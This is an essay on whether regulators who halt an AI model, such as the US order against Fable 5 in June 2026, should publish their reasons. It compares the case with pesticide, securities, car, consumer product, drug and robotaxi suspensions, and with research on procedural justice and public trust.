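In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, about a week after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. It gave that reason publicly, and people could understand it without knowing how reactors work. Some reasons for halting an AI model would be just as easy to state in a sentence.

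Treating urgency as a separate question, as the NRC does, would be useful for AI. In June, the US government could have had good grounds for restricting Fable 5 eventually but poor grounds for doing it 90 minutes after a phone call. Its letter to Anthropic apparently didn't address that difference.

**DCPA.** EPA gave by far the longest explanation of the four. In a rat study, low doses of DCPA disturbed thyroid hormones in fetuses without affecting the mothers. The harmful dose was 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, and EPA estimated that some farm workers were absorbing up to 2.42. It feared that children would suffer lasting brain damage that nobody would ever trace to a pesticide.

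The only manufacturer, AMVAC, had already promised to stop selling the product and had proposed stricter labels. EPA explained that this was not enough because farmers still had stocks and the agency could not enforce the promise. One proposal would have limited how much of the product each worker could handle in a day. This raised the calculated safety margin to 98, against a target of 100, but EPA rejected it because nobody could track whether workers kept to the limit. Because EPA gave these figures, a critic who thinks it was being pedantic can dispute them.

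EPA could give this much detail because the emergency had developed slowly. It asked AMVAC for the study in 2013, received it in August 2022, and published its own assessment of the risk in May 2023. It then spent much of the next year negotiating. An agency that learns of a jailbreak one day cannot reasonably be expected to write thirteen pages by the next.

DCPA may be only weak evidence that demanding paperwork discourages officials from acting. According to the EPA (2024) announcement, the agency had not taken emergency action of this kind for almost 40 years. But manufacturers may usually give in before emergency action is needed, and most of the delay over DCPA came from waiting for the company's data. EPA could also have announced the order sooner. The order is dated 2 August and took effect on signature, but EPA didn't announce it until 6 August, so farmers could apparently have broken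 the ban for four days without having heard of it.

The law also limits how long EPA can rely on its initial judgment. If the manufacturer requests a hearing on the suspension, the hearing must normally begin within five days. The suspension lapses after 90 days unless EPA starts proceedings to cancel the product. A later EPA (2024) notice records that AMVAC told the agency it would withdraw DCPA voluntarily, so neither limit mattered and no judge reviewed the thirteen pages.

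**Trading suspensions.** The SEC, the agency in the Chenery cases, can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten days without a hearing. In April 1975 it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, whose share price was allegedly being manipulated. It kept issuing new ten-day orders, 37 in all, which froze the shares for a year. It had previously frozen them for more than a year.

Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 of the shares, took the SEC to court and argued the case himself. He won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978). The Court ruled that the SEC could suspend trading for at most ten days over any "single set of circumstances", no matter how many times it decided that a suspension was necessary. If the SEC wanted longer, it had to use its other powers, most of which required notice and a hearing. When the ten days ran out, it could also tell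 investors what it knew and let them judge for themselves.

The majority based this on the wording of the statute. Justice William Brennan agreed with the result but focused more on the SEC's failure to explain its suspensions. Nearly every public notice had contained the same sentence, which stated that the public interest and the protection of investors required a suspension. Sloan got some internal memos through a freedom of information request, but with large parts removed. Brennan called it "obscurantism run riot" that the SEC, when it finally offered to hear Sloan, required him to explain under oath why its conclusions were wrong, although it had never told him what they were.

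Brennan also saw that the ban on renewals would not work without reasons. The Court had left open whether the SEC could issue a second order if it discovered a new problem. An agency that never gives its reasons can always imply that it has found one, and shareholders can't check. Likewise, if a regulator can renew a 30-day AI halt by saying only that "the risk remains", the time limit achieves very little. The regulator has to explain what it has learned since the first order, or why the developer hasn't fixed the original problem.

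The SEC now tends to say more. In March 2020 it suspended trading in shares of a little-known company called Zoom Technologies. The SEC explained, in one sentence any investor could understand, that it doubted the available information about the company and that investors seemed to be confusing the company with the video-calling firm Zoom.

### What a day of writing costs

Even a short delay can be too long if the danger is great enough. Whether officials should have to give reasons before a halt depends on how much harm the delay allows and how much a mistaken halt costs. Requiring reasons first pays only if

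(1 − p) × c × d > p × h × t

where

- p is the chance that the danger is real
- h is the harm per hour that a halt would prevent
- t is the number of hours that writing delays the halt
- c is the hourly cost of a mistaken halt
- d is the number of hours by which reasons shorten a mistaken halt

The left side is the expected saving when the halt is a mistake. The right side is the expected harm while officials write.

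Suppose a regulator hears that criminals may be using an AI model to empty small firms' bank accounts. (All the numbers here are invented.) The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that this is true. If it is, a halt would prevent thefts of $50,000 an hour. A proper statement of reasons takes 24 hours to write. A mistaken halt would cost the developer and its customers $2,000 an hour, but they could get it lifted 120 hours sooner if they had the reasons.

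The expected saving is 0.8 × $2,000 × 120, or $192,000, and the expected harm is 0.2 × $50,000 × 24, or $240,000. Because the expected harm is greater, the regulator should not wait for the statement.

Now suppose the regulator halts the model at once and publishes its reasons within 72 hours. Writing no longer delays the halt, so the right side falls to zero. The reasons help less because they arrive later. If the developer can't start arguing until the 72 hours are up, the reasons shorten a mistaken halt by perhaps 48 hours instead of 120, which still saves 0.8 × $2,000 × 48, or $76,800. Compared with a halt that the regulator never explains, writing first loses $48,000 on average and writing within 72 hours gains $76,800, less the cost of the officials' time.

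A short note with the halt could improve on this. Delaying the halt by an hour to write it costs an expected $10,000 in thefts, which the note makes up for if it shortens a mistaken halt by another six and a quarter hours. A note such as "We believe that criminals are using this model to get into accounts at three banks" might easily do that, if the developer can check its records overnight and show that criminals aren't doing this.

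The case against writing first is less certain than the case for writing within 72 hours. If the regulator put the chance of real danger at 15% instead of 20%, waiting for the full statement would be better, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely on the first evening. Officials may also realize while drafting that an order is mistaken and decide not to issue it. If that prevented an 18-day halt like the one in June, d would be 432 hours and writing first would be much better. But officials cannot count on noticing every mistake as they draft. If the feared attack could kill people, h would be so large that almost no delay would be acceptable.

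The formula counts only the harm that a halt would prevent. If criminals can do the same thing with another model, halting this one may prevent very little. If, as Anthropic argued, this was true of Fable 5, the government had more time to write its reasons than it thought.

A 72-hour deadline for giving reasons would not have slowed the government. Lutnick's reasons would have been due on the Monday after his letter, when the halt still had fifteen days left.

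### Would officials obey such a rule in a real emergency?

The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule has made the best-known argument that legal limits on officials would not hold in an emergency. *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) draws on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that no legislature can foresee what an emergency will require and write rules for it. Vermeule argues that American law therefore contains "black holes", where a statute exempts officials from legal control altogether, and "grey holes", where the usual tests still apply on paper but judges apply them so leniently that almost any action passes. A judge who is asked during a crisis whether an order was "arbitrary" knows less than the government does and doesn't want the blame if something goes wrong. Vermeule thinks these holes are unavoidable and that hoping to close them is utopian.

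American export law, which is exempt from most court review, fits this description fairly well. If Vermeule is right, a duty to give reasons within 72 hours would produce sentences like the SEC's in 1975, and judges would accept them. Sloan's victory is only partial evidence against this view. The Supreme Court stopped the SEC two years after the last order had expired, and nobody considered trading in Canadian Javelin a threat to national security.

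David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, had defended the opposite view in *The Constitution of Law* (2006), and Vermeule was partly responding to it. Dyzenhaus thinks that grey holes are worse than black ones because they make uncontrolled power look lawful. He accepts that a legislature can't list every emergency in advance, but he thinks law is more than such lists. It also includes the expectation that officials will justify their actions to the people affected, which can survive an emergency if legislatures and judges insist on it. On his account, judges who defer to the government in a crisis could choose not to.

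One of Vermeule's main examples is Liversidge v Anderson (1941). A wartime regulation let the British Home Secretary detain people whom he had "reasonable cause" to believe were hostile, and the House of Lords decided that he only had to think he had reasonable cause. Lord Atkin dissented, and British judges have since adopted his view, though Vermeule could fairly reply that they did so after the war. But the same regulation required officials to tell detainees the grounds for their detention, so that they could argue their case before an advisory committee. The government made that rule while it was fighting Germany and applied it to people it suspected of helping the enemy, so it evidently did not believe that an emergency made explanations impossible.

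The two professors disagree mostly about judges, but rival developers, security researchers and members of Congress can also point out the flaws in a bad public explanation, without going to court. Vermeule himself argued, with Eric Posner in *The Executive Unbound* (2011), that politics and public opinion restrain American presidents far more than law does. If so, it matters more that the public can read why the government halted a model.

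## How do product safety agencies explain recalls and suspensions?

Agencies rarely order emergency groundings or plant closures, but they recall products every week and have settled routines for telling the public why. The table compares five of these routines with California's 2023 suspension of Cruise's driverless taxis, the closest case to an AI halt.

| Stop | Who writes the public explanation | When the public gets it | What usually stays private |
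|---|---|---|---|
| US car recall | The carmaker | After a report due within five working days of finding a defect | Most raw warranty and repair data |
| US consumer product warning | The regulator, after consulting the maker | After 15 days' notice to the maker, or sooner in an emergency | Much of what the maker reported |
| US drug recall | The regulator, and often the company | In a weekly list | Most of the investigation |
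| US clinical hold | The company, if it chooses to | When the company announces it | The regulator's letter |
| EU Safety Gate notice | A national authority | After the authority notifies the European Commission | The full test report |
| Cruise suspension | The regulator | The same day | The facts, and the conditions for lifting it |

### Cars: the maker writes the report

A carmaker that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) lists what the report must contain:

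- which vehicles the maker is recalling, and how they differ from similar ones it is not recalling
- how many there are, and what percentage probably have the defect
- what the defect is and what danger it creates
- a dated chronology of the events that led to the decision, with a summary of warranty claims and reports from the field
- the plan for repairs and for telling owners

A vehicle maker's first report on a defect can leave out some information the maker doesn't have yet, but it must identify the vehicles and describe the defect and the danger.

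A comparison like the one with similar vehicles would be especially useful in an AI halt. The Commerce Department never publicly explained how Fable 5 differed from other models with similar hacking abilities. If officials had been required to fill in a form with a field for this comparison, leaving it blank would have been obvious.

According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*, the maker's defect report is public whether the maker started the recall or the agency ordered it. Owners must get a letter within 60 days. Edmunds' *How NHTSA Gets Cars Recalled*, a guide for drivers, notes that most recalls are called voluntary, though many follow an NHTSA investigation. A maker therefore can't avoid publicly explaining a defect by agreeing to a recall before the agency orders one.

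If a manufacturer won't agree to a recall, the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) must explain its reasons for seeking one. *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the agency to send the manufacturer the information behind its initial decision, publish a notice, and generally let any interested person see the information. Anyone can then argue for or against a recall before the final decision.

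NHTSA withholds some evidence. Manufacturers regularly send it data that might reveal a defect early, and NHTSA's *Compendium for Manufacturers of Tires* lists warranty claims and field reports among the data the agency treats as confidential. Outsiders can read the manufacturer's summary but can't check it against everything the manufacturer had.

The five days also start only when someone decides that a defect exists, and a maker can delay that decision. In February 2014 General Motors began recalling small cars whose ignition switches could slip, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Its first public chronology began in 2004, but a revised one in March traced the first signs of trouble to 2001. The reporting rule had not made GM act in time, but the chronology gave investigators and victims' families dates to check. A regulator that halts an AI model could publish a similar chronology,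 which would show, for instance, whether it tested the model before or after ordering the halt.

### Consumer goods: the regulator consults the maker first

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household goods, from cribs to treadmills. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act limits what it can publish about a product when readers could easily identify the maker. U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information* sets out the procedure:

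1. The commission sends the maker a summary of what it plans to publish, normally at least 15 days ahead, and lets it comment.
2. It takes "reasonable steps" to make sure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair.
3. If the maker says a document is inaccurate and the commission disagrees, it normally gives at least five more days' notice. The maker can ask a court to block publication, but the court can do so only if the commission skipped those reasonable steps.
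4. The commission publishes, and includes the maker's comments if the maker asks.

The commission can shorten both waiting periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety requires it. If it publishes inaccurate or misleading information that reflects badly on a product, it must publish a retraction in an equivalent way.

A case involving Peloton, an exercise equipment company, tested this procedure in 2021. In March, Peloton announced that a child had died in an accident involving its Tread+ treadmill. The commission said it was investigating, but more than three weeks later it had given no further guidance, according to Schakowsky (2021), who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection. CPSC's *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023) records that Peloton had left some customers' contact details out of its report to the commission, which had to subpoena the information.

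On 17 April the commission made the emergency finding and published a warning without Peloton's agreement. CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021) reproduces the warning. The commission knew of 39 incidents, including the death, and urged people with small children or pets to stop using the machine. It explained that at least one incident had apparently happened while a parent was running, so locking the treadmill between uses would not be enough. Underneath, it printed Peloton's reply that the warning was "inaccurate and misleading" and that the treadmill was safe if owners followed the instructions.

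Peloton denied trying to delay the warning and said it had been correcting errors. A spokesperson told Good Morning America that 15 of the 39 incidents involved objects and one involved a pet (*Consumer regulatory agency issues urgent warning*). This context was useful, but the other 23 incidents involved children. Peloton also had a lot to lose, and its shares fell 10% on the next trading day (Wahba, 2021, *Peloton shares tank as feud with consumer agency over treadmills heats up*).

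Peloton agreed to a recall on 5 May, and its chief executive, John Foley, apologised in CPSC (2021) for the company's initial response. Peloton later paid a penalty of about $19 million to settle charges that included failing to report the hazard immediately. By the time it filed its report, it had more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects being pulled under the treadmill, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023). The warning that Peloton called misleading had, if anything, understated the problem. Consulting a company makes a public statement more accurate only if the company shares what it knows. An AI developer likewise holds most of the records that would show how people had misused its model.

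### Is section 6(b) a gag order?

On the day of a 2021 recall, the acting chairman of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission complained that the agency often had to negotiate with companies for weeks before it could warn anyone. He said that no other federal health and safety agency faced this restriction (Adler, 2021, *Statement of Acting Chairman Robert Adler on the Recall*).

The strongest evidence for his view is the case of a baby sleeper, Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play. *Delay and Secrecy* (Gregg, 2019), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, describes how the commission warned parents in May 2018 about "inclined sleep products" without naming any, although it knew that several babies had died in the Rock 'n Play. Few parents would have recognised their own sleeper from that phrase. The public learned the details only because commission staff accidentally sent unredacted data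 to the magazine Consumer Reports, and Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million sleepers in April 2019. Gregg identified section 6(b) only as the likely reason for the vague warning, but a congressional investigation in 2021 also emphasised its role, according to Consumer Reports' *CR supports CPSC proposals to reduce corporate secrecy about safety risks*.

The commission can overrule companies' objections, and companies failed to block or reverse publication in the four court cases Gregg describes, so Gregg's claim that they have a "virtual veto" is too strong. The delay seems to come mostly from paperwork, negotiation and officials' fear of being sued. In 2014 the commission sent companies 6,639 notices of planned disclosures, nearly all by post.

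In *The CPSC and Consumer Product Information*, Gentine (2019), a product liability lawyer, defends the rule restricting disclosure from the industry's side, arguing that the commission receives less certain information than NHTSA does. Carmakers report a defect once they have identified one, but makers of consumer goods must report anything that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a defect exists. Some of these reports will turn out to be wrong, and people are likely to believe a false accusation that carries a government logo. Trade associations have also warned that easier disclosure could make companies less willing to cooperate.

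This is a good argument for checking facts before publishing them, but a weaker one for waiting 15 days, particularly once children have been hurt. Gentine also suggests that in an emergency the commission can discuss a type of product instead of naming a specific product, as it did with the sleepers.

More recent practice suggests that officials' willingness to use the exceptions matters as much as the rule itself. In August 2025 the commission dropped a long-delayed rewrite of its section 6(b) regulation and wrote in *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (CPSC, 2025) that it did not regard the section as a bar to disclosure. It later reported issuing a record number of warnings without the company's agreement (CPSC, 2026). In *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025*, Mays (2026) counted 422 recalls that year and calculated that there would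 have been 541 if every company named in a warning had cooperated. But many of the warnings concerned little-known overseas sellers, who are less likely than Peloton to hire lawyers and contest them.

For AI, a regulator could adopt the right of reply without the waiting period. If the Commerce Department had published a statement on 12 June with a paragraph from Anthropic underneath, readers could have compared the two accounts that evening.

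### Medicines: public recalls and private holds

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts recalls into three classes, from Class I, for products that could well cause serious harm or death, to Class III, for those unlikely to harm anyone. It publishes a weekly report listing each recall with the product, the batch numbers and a short reason, such as a failed sterility test. The agency can delay the announcement if the news would cause patients needless and harmful anxiety before they could talk to a doctor.

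The FDA is far more secretive about clinical holds, which are orders that stop a trial of an experimental drug or prevent it from starting. It can impose a hold by telephone with a brief explanation, and must send the company a written explanation within 30 days. But it normally won't even confirm that a company has applied to test a drug unless this is already public. Companies often announce holds in their own words because their investors need to know.

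A study of rejected drugs, rather than halted trials, shows how much of the FDA's reasoning a company's announcement can leave out. In the 2015 BMJ study, FDA researcher Peter Lurie and colleagues compared 61 complete response letters, which explain why the FDA declined to approve a drug, with what the companies had told the public. The companies' press releases covered only about 14% of the points in the letters. That figure alone proves little, because a press release can't cover every minor comment on manufacturing. But seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the corresponding press releases mentioned this.

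In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, for drugs it had since approved. In September it released 89 more, including letters for drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish new ones soon after sending them. It removes trade secrets and personal information before publishing the letters.

A rejected drug isn't yet on sale, so these letters are more like an order that blocks a model's release than one that withdraws a model already in use. Lurie's results still apply to any system in which only the recipient gets the reasons. In June the public relied on Anthropic's description of what officials had told it. That description may have been fair, but the study suggests that readers should not count on a company to pass on the points that hurt it most.

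### Europe: a short notice with a test result

In the EU, national authorities report dangerous consumer products to the European Commission, which publishes notices on its Safety Gate website. A typical notice about a plastic doll shows a photograph and gives the model number and the risk. It might record that a laboratory found that a restricted softening chemical made up 20% of the plastic's weight, that the doll therefore breaks EU chemicals rules, and that the authority ordered shops to withdraw it.

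Two sentences are enough because the EU had already set a limit, 0.1% for several of these chemicals, so a reader can see why 20% is too much.

Since December 2024, the EU has also required companies writing recall notices for consumers to avoid words that make a danger sound smaller, such as "voluntary" and "precautionary". A similar rule would be awkward for officials who halt an AI system on limited evidence, since "precautionary" might be the most honest word for their decision.

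### Cruise: a published decision without the facts

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), published the same day, listed four grounds and the regulation behind each:

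- The vehicles were not safe for the public's operation.
- Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.
- Something that Cruise or its staff had done, or failed to do, made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
- Public safety required an immediate suspension.

The DMV cited its legal powers and the standards it had applied, which is more than the Commerce Department did publicly in June 2026. But it did not mention the crash or explain how the facts met any of the four standards. It set no end date, and it told Cruise, but not the public, what the company had to do to get its permits back. Another robotaxi company could not have worked out from the statement whether its own software had the same problem.

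The missing facts came out that day because the news site Vice obtained the full order. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reported that the DMV accused Cruise of failing to disclose that the taxi had moved again after the collision. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the whole video. *Cruise shuts down self driving cars due to California safety concerns* quoted a finding in the order that the taxis might not be able to react safely when a pedestrian is involved. Cruise had five days to appeal, but instead stopped its driverless taxis across the United States.

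Even the DMV's bare statement on Cruise was useful to San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu. The same day, he cited the suspension in urging a second state regulator to reverse its approval of more robotaxis (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023).

The best technical explanation came from Cruise, which filed a defect report covering 950 vehicles with NHTSA in November under the car recall rules. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and it changed the software.

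The dispute about the video took longer to settle. In January 2024 Cruise published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The lawyers concluded that staff had tried to play officials the full video, but that a bad internet connection had probably interrupted it and nobody had mentioned the dragging. They did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with NHTSA. Although NHTSA is a different agency from the DMV, the admission made the DMV's charge look much more credible than Cruise had first suggested. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits.

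The DMV accused Cruise of bad conduct as well as of having an unsafe product, and the American officials did the same to Anthropic in June. Misrepresentation was a legal ground for suspension in California, so the DMV had to formally accuse Cruise of it, and Cruise could have appealed. The officials accused Anthropic of recklessness only in remarks to reporters.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

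A recall notice has to tell owners what to do. A recalled treadmill stays in the home until its owner acts, so the CPSC has to persuade people that it is dangerous. Halting a hosted model cuts off all its users at once, even if they don't know why, which removes the most practical reason for officials to explain the decision. Users would still sometimes need to act. If officials halted a model because it had been writing insecure code, for example, customers would need to check the code they had already installed. Open-weight models are much more like treadmills because people keep their copies, so a convincing public warning may be a regulator's best remaining tool.

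Most recalls are also voluntary, at least formally, and the company often helps write the announcement, whereas Anthropic did not agree to the June order. Still, a rule like NHTSA's, which requires the same public report whether or not the agency ordered the recall, would be valuable for AI. It could have covered OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, which was a response to a government request rather than an order.

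Product defects are usually easier to describe and test than weaknesses in AI models. A carmaker can identify the faulty switch, and a laboratory can measure a chemical in a doll. A model's weakness might appear in one attempt out of fifty and depend on the exact wording of a prompt, and rival models may share it. AI regulators also rarely have an agreed limit like the EU's 0.1%, so they may have to set a standard and apply it on the same day, and would then need to explain it more fully than a Safety Gate notice does. Still, Cruise's estimate of how many million miles its cars would drive per crash shows that a company can describe even a rare software failure in a way that outsiders can debate.

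Publishing a product defect rarely helps an attacker, since nobody can use the Peloton warning to hurt children in other people's homes. Software defects are different, including those in cars. In July 2015 two security researchers showed that they could take control of a Jeep over the mobile phone network while somebody was driving it. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles within days and publicly explained the danger, but by then it had arranged for the network to block the route the researchers had used. Taking a hosted model offline similarly blocks attacks on it, but the same method might still work on a competitor's model, so the regulator would have to warn other developers before describing the weakness in detail.

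## Does explaining a stop preserve public trust?

Explaining a stop probably helps a body keep the public's trust, but usually only a little. People's reactions depend more on whether they like the decision and whether they trusted the body beforehand. The evidence comes from schools, inspectorates and vaccines, and nobody seems to have tested the effect of explaining an AI halt.

Most of this research measures perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a body's right to decide. Researchers ask questions such as "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?" The answers don't show whether the decision deserves acceptance. A government that halted a model to punish its developer might persuade most people to accept its decision with a good cover story.

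### Fair procedures and unwelcome decisions

The hope that explanations build trust comes largely from research on procedural justice, the idea that people care about how an authority treats them as well as what it decides. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984, and about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts behaved fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate, and those who saw them as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law. Other researchers have found similar links many times.

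Links between perceived fairness and trust don't show that officials can earn trust by changing their behaviour. Someone who already likes the police may remember the same traffic stop as fairer than someone who doesn't. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that research had not plausibly shown that fair treatment by police makes people obey the law more. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), they reviewed the newer evidence and reached a similar conclusion.

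Randomised trials of police stops have given mixed results. In Queensland, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues had officers at half of 60 roadside breath-testing operations follow a script that explained why they were stopping drivers and asked for their views. Those drivers thought better of the police afterwards. But when Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford ran a similar trial in Scotland, drivers who met the retrained officers trusted them slightly less. Both trials combined explanations with politeness and a chance to speak, so neither can isolate the effect of giving reasons.

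*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reported 27 Swedish experiments on how much procedure matters when people dislike the result. In some, participants read about a decision to ban or allow religious symbols in schools. In others, the researchers gave real school classes an average of about $290 and asked them to choose between donating it to Doctors Without Borders and spending it on a party. The researchers varied who made the decision and how fairly, and compared people who got the result they wanted with people who didn't.

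People's acceptance of a decision consistently depended about twice as much on getting the result they preferred as on the procedure. In one experiment with 312 travellers at Gothenburg's central station, letting citizens vote instead of leaving the decision to experts had an estimated effect on acceptance of 0.10, compared with 0.40 for liking the outcome. It rarely made any difference whether experts or elected politicians decided.

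None of the 27 experiments varied whether the decision-maker gave reasons, so they don't rule out a large effect from a good explanation. But most users of a halted model lose something they wanted to keep, so officials should expect many of them to object, however fair the process was.

### Reasons seem to help more than open meetings

*When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy* (de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2014) tested explanations more directly, by comparing the effect of telling people why a decision was made with that of showing them how it was made. Participants read about a school that was adopting new rules of conduct. Some learned the reasons for the rules, and others learned about the discussions that led to them. Learning the reasons made people more willing to accept the decision, but learning about the discussions did not.

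An earlier paper on these experiments, *Does transparency generate legitimacy*, concluded that decision-makers could meet behind closed doors and still gain significantly by carefully explaining the result afterwards. Opening the meeting as well helped only if the people in it argued respectfully and rationally. By that standard, a transcript of the quarrelsome calls between the White House and Anthropic on 12 June would have helped the government much less than a page of reasons.

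Openness can also backfire, especially on contested subjects. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, de Fine Licht (2014) built on earlier findings that openness may make political decisions seem less legitimate, and argued that it helps less when a decision trades human life or well-being against something else. Many AI halts would involve that kind of trade.

The school experiments concerned rules that nobody would mind much. Closing a school is closer to halting an AI deployment, because it takes away something people rely on. *Det är inte över förrän det är över* ("It's not over until it's over"; de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, 2023) summarises two experiments about a fictional closure. In the first, 2,911 participants read about a school in their own municipality, and in the second, 3,704 participants imagined that their own child went there.

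The researchers varied whether officials had consulted parents before the decision and what the officials did afterwards. Participants who imagined being parents reacted better when officials announced the closure to them directly, explained what it would achieve (better teaching, for example), and gave them a say in how to carry it out. This was true whether or not officials had consulted parents beforehand.

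That is encouraging for emergency halts, where there may be no time to consult anyone first. It also suggests that officials should send the explanation directly to users instead of leaving them to find it in the news. A halt order could require the developer to show the government's statement to anyone who opens the app. But reading about a school closure is much less upsetting than living through one, and the researchers warn that real disputes may go differently.

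The experiment closest to an AI halt involved Dutch regulators. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues assigned a representative sample of 1,546 adults to read about one of three agencies: the financial markets authority, the health care inspectorate or the education inspectorate. Some people read only general information about their assigned agency. The rest read about its decision to punish or not punish a rule-breaker, with or without an explanation of how or why the agency made that decision.

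Learning about the decision raised trust in the health and education inspectorates, but not significantly in the financial regulator. Adding the reasons raised trust noticeably more than other kinds of openness only for the education inspectorate. These differences between agencies may be partly chance, because the experiment had fifteen groups of about 100 people each, and groups that small can reliably reveal only fairly large differences. The results are therefore weak evidence that explanations work for schools but not for technical subjects like finance or, by extension, AI. Three of the six researchers also worked for agencies in the experiment, though the mixed results don't appear to favor those agencies.

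A legal right to information doesn't seem to raise trust by itself. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, researchers told some American adults about the Freedom of Information Act or about open government data. This had no effect on their trust in government agencies, or slightly lowered it. A law requiring public reasons for AI halts would probably not raise trust in the regulator until people had read some of those reasons.

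### "Because I have to make copies"

An experiment suggests that people sometimes accept a reason without noticing that it is empty. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had someone approach people at a university copying machine in New York and ask to go first. Some of the 120 people heard no reason, some heard that the person was in a rush, and others heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use the machine.

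The favour counted as small if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and big if they had more. Silicon Canals gives the shares who agreed:

| Reason given | Small favour | Big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but only the real reason helped for big ones. The usual interpretation is that people respond to the word "because" out of habit when little is at stake, and pay attention when the favour is more burdensome.

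Only about 15 people heard each version of the small request, though, so the rise from 60% to 93% is a difference of only five people. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. According to *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a critical post on a Columbia University statistics blog, other researchers have cited the paper more than 1,500 times, often without scepticism. The post also mentions a partial replication from 1985, in which Valerie Folkes ran three more experiments at copying machines and concluded that people did pay attention to how good the reason was, even for small favours. Langer and colleagues disputed this.

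The result is shaky, but it shows what could go wrong if officials used acceptance to measure the quality of their reasons. A halt is a small favour to ask of a casual chatbot user. A regulator that wants only that person's acceptance might do just as well with "the public interest requires a suspension", the kind of sentence the SEC repeated for a year in the Canadian Javelin case. It would be a larger favour to ask of a company like Legion, which had built its product on the halted model and would want to know what the danger was.

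In *The limits of procedural justice*, the policing scholar David Thacher argues that if researchers discover police tactics that make people comply, somebody still has to ask whether those tactics are moral and legal. A body can legitimately want people to accept its halt orders, but its approval rating could be high whether the public has checked its reasons or nobody has read them.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause

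Vaccine suspensions provide some evidence from real stops. On 13 April 2021, American health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six recipients developed a rare kind of blood clot in the brain. The agencies publicly explained their reasons that day and lifted the pause ten days later. Many people feared that the pause would put Americans off vaccines altogether.

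Pausing a vaccine over blood clots doesn't seem to have made hesitancy grow faster. For *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022) surveyed 56,193 unvaccinated adults online. The share who were hesitant or opposed grew by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off.

These trends are hard to interpret because keen people kept getting vaccinated and leaving the group, so hesitancy among the unvaccinated could rise without anybody changing their mind. A better approach is to ask the same people twice. According to Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021), researchers surveyed 1,143 unvaccinated people before the pause and again after it began. Their attitudes were stable, with a slight shift in favour of vaccination,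 but the second survey was less than a week into the pause.

The paused vaccine itself did much worse. SurveyMonkey's *Demand for J&J vaccine plummets, but vaccine confidence holds mostly steady* reports that among unvaccinated people who were unsure about getting a shot, the share willing to take Johnson & Johnson's fell from 33% to 17% within a week of the announcement, while willingness to take its two competitors rose slightly. A clear explanation may protect trust in a regulator or a whole industry without protecting the product. An AI developer may not regain its customers when a halted model returns, which is one more reason for officials to get the facts right.

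Salmon and colleagues also gave people a short description of the safety problem and asked how it affected their trust in the system that monitors vaccines. About 34% trusted it more and 40% reported no change. The average hides a sharp split between people who trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, and people who didn't:

| | Trusted the monitoring system more | Trusted it less |
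|---|---|---|
| People who trusted the CDC | 47% | 13% |
| People who did not | 19% | 52% |

An explanation of an AI halt would probably divide people in the same way. Americans who distrusted the Trump administration in June 2026 might have read a detailed case against Fable 5 as an elaborate excuse. The administration should not have expected a statement to win over its opponents, though that doesn't mean it should have stayed silent.

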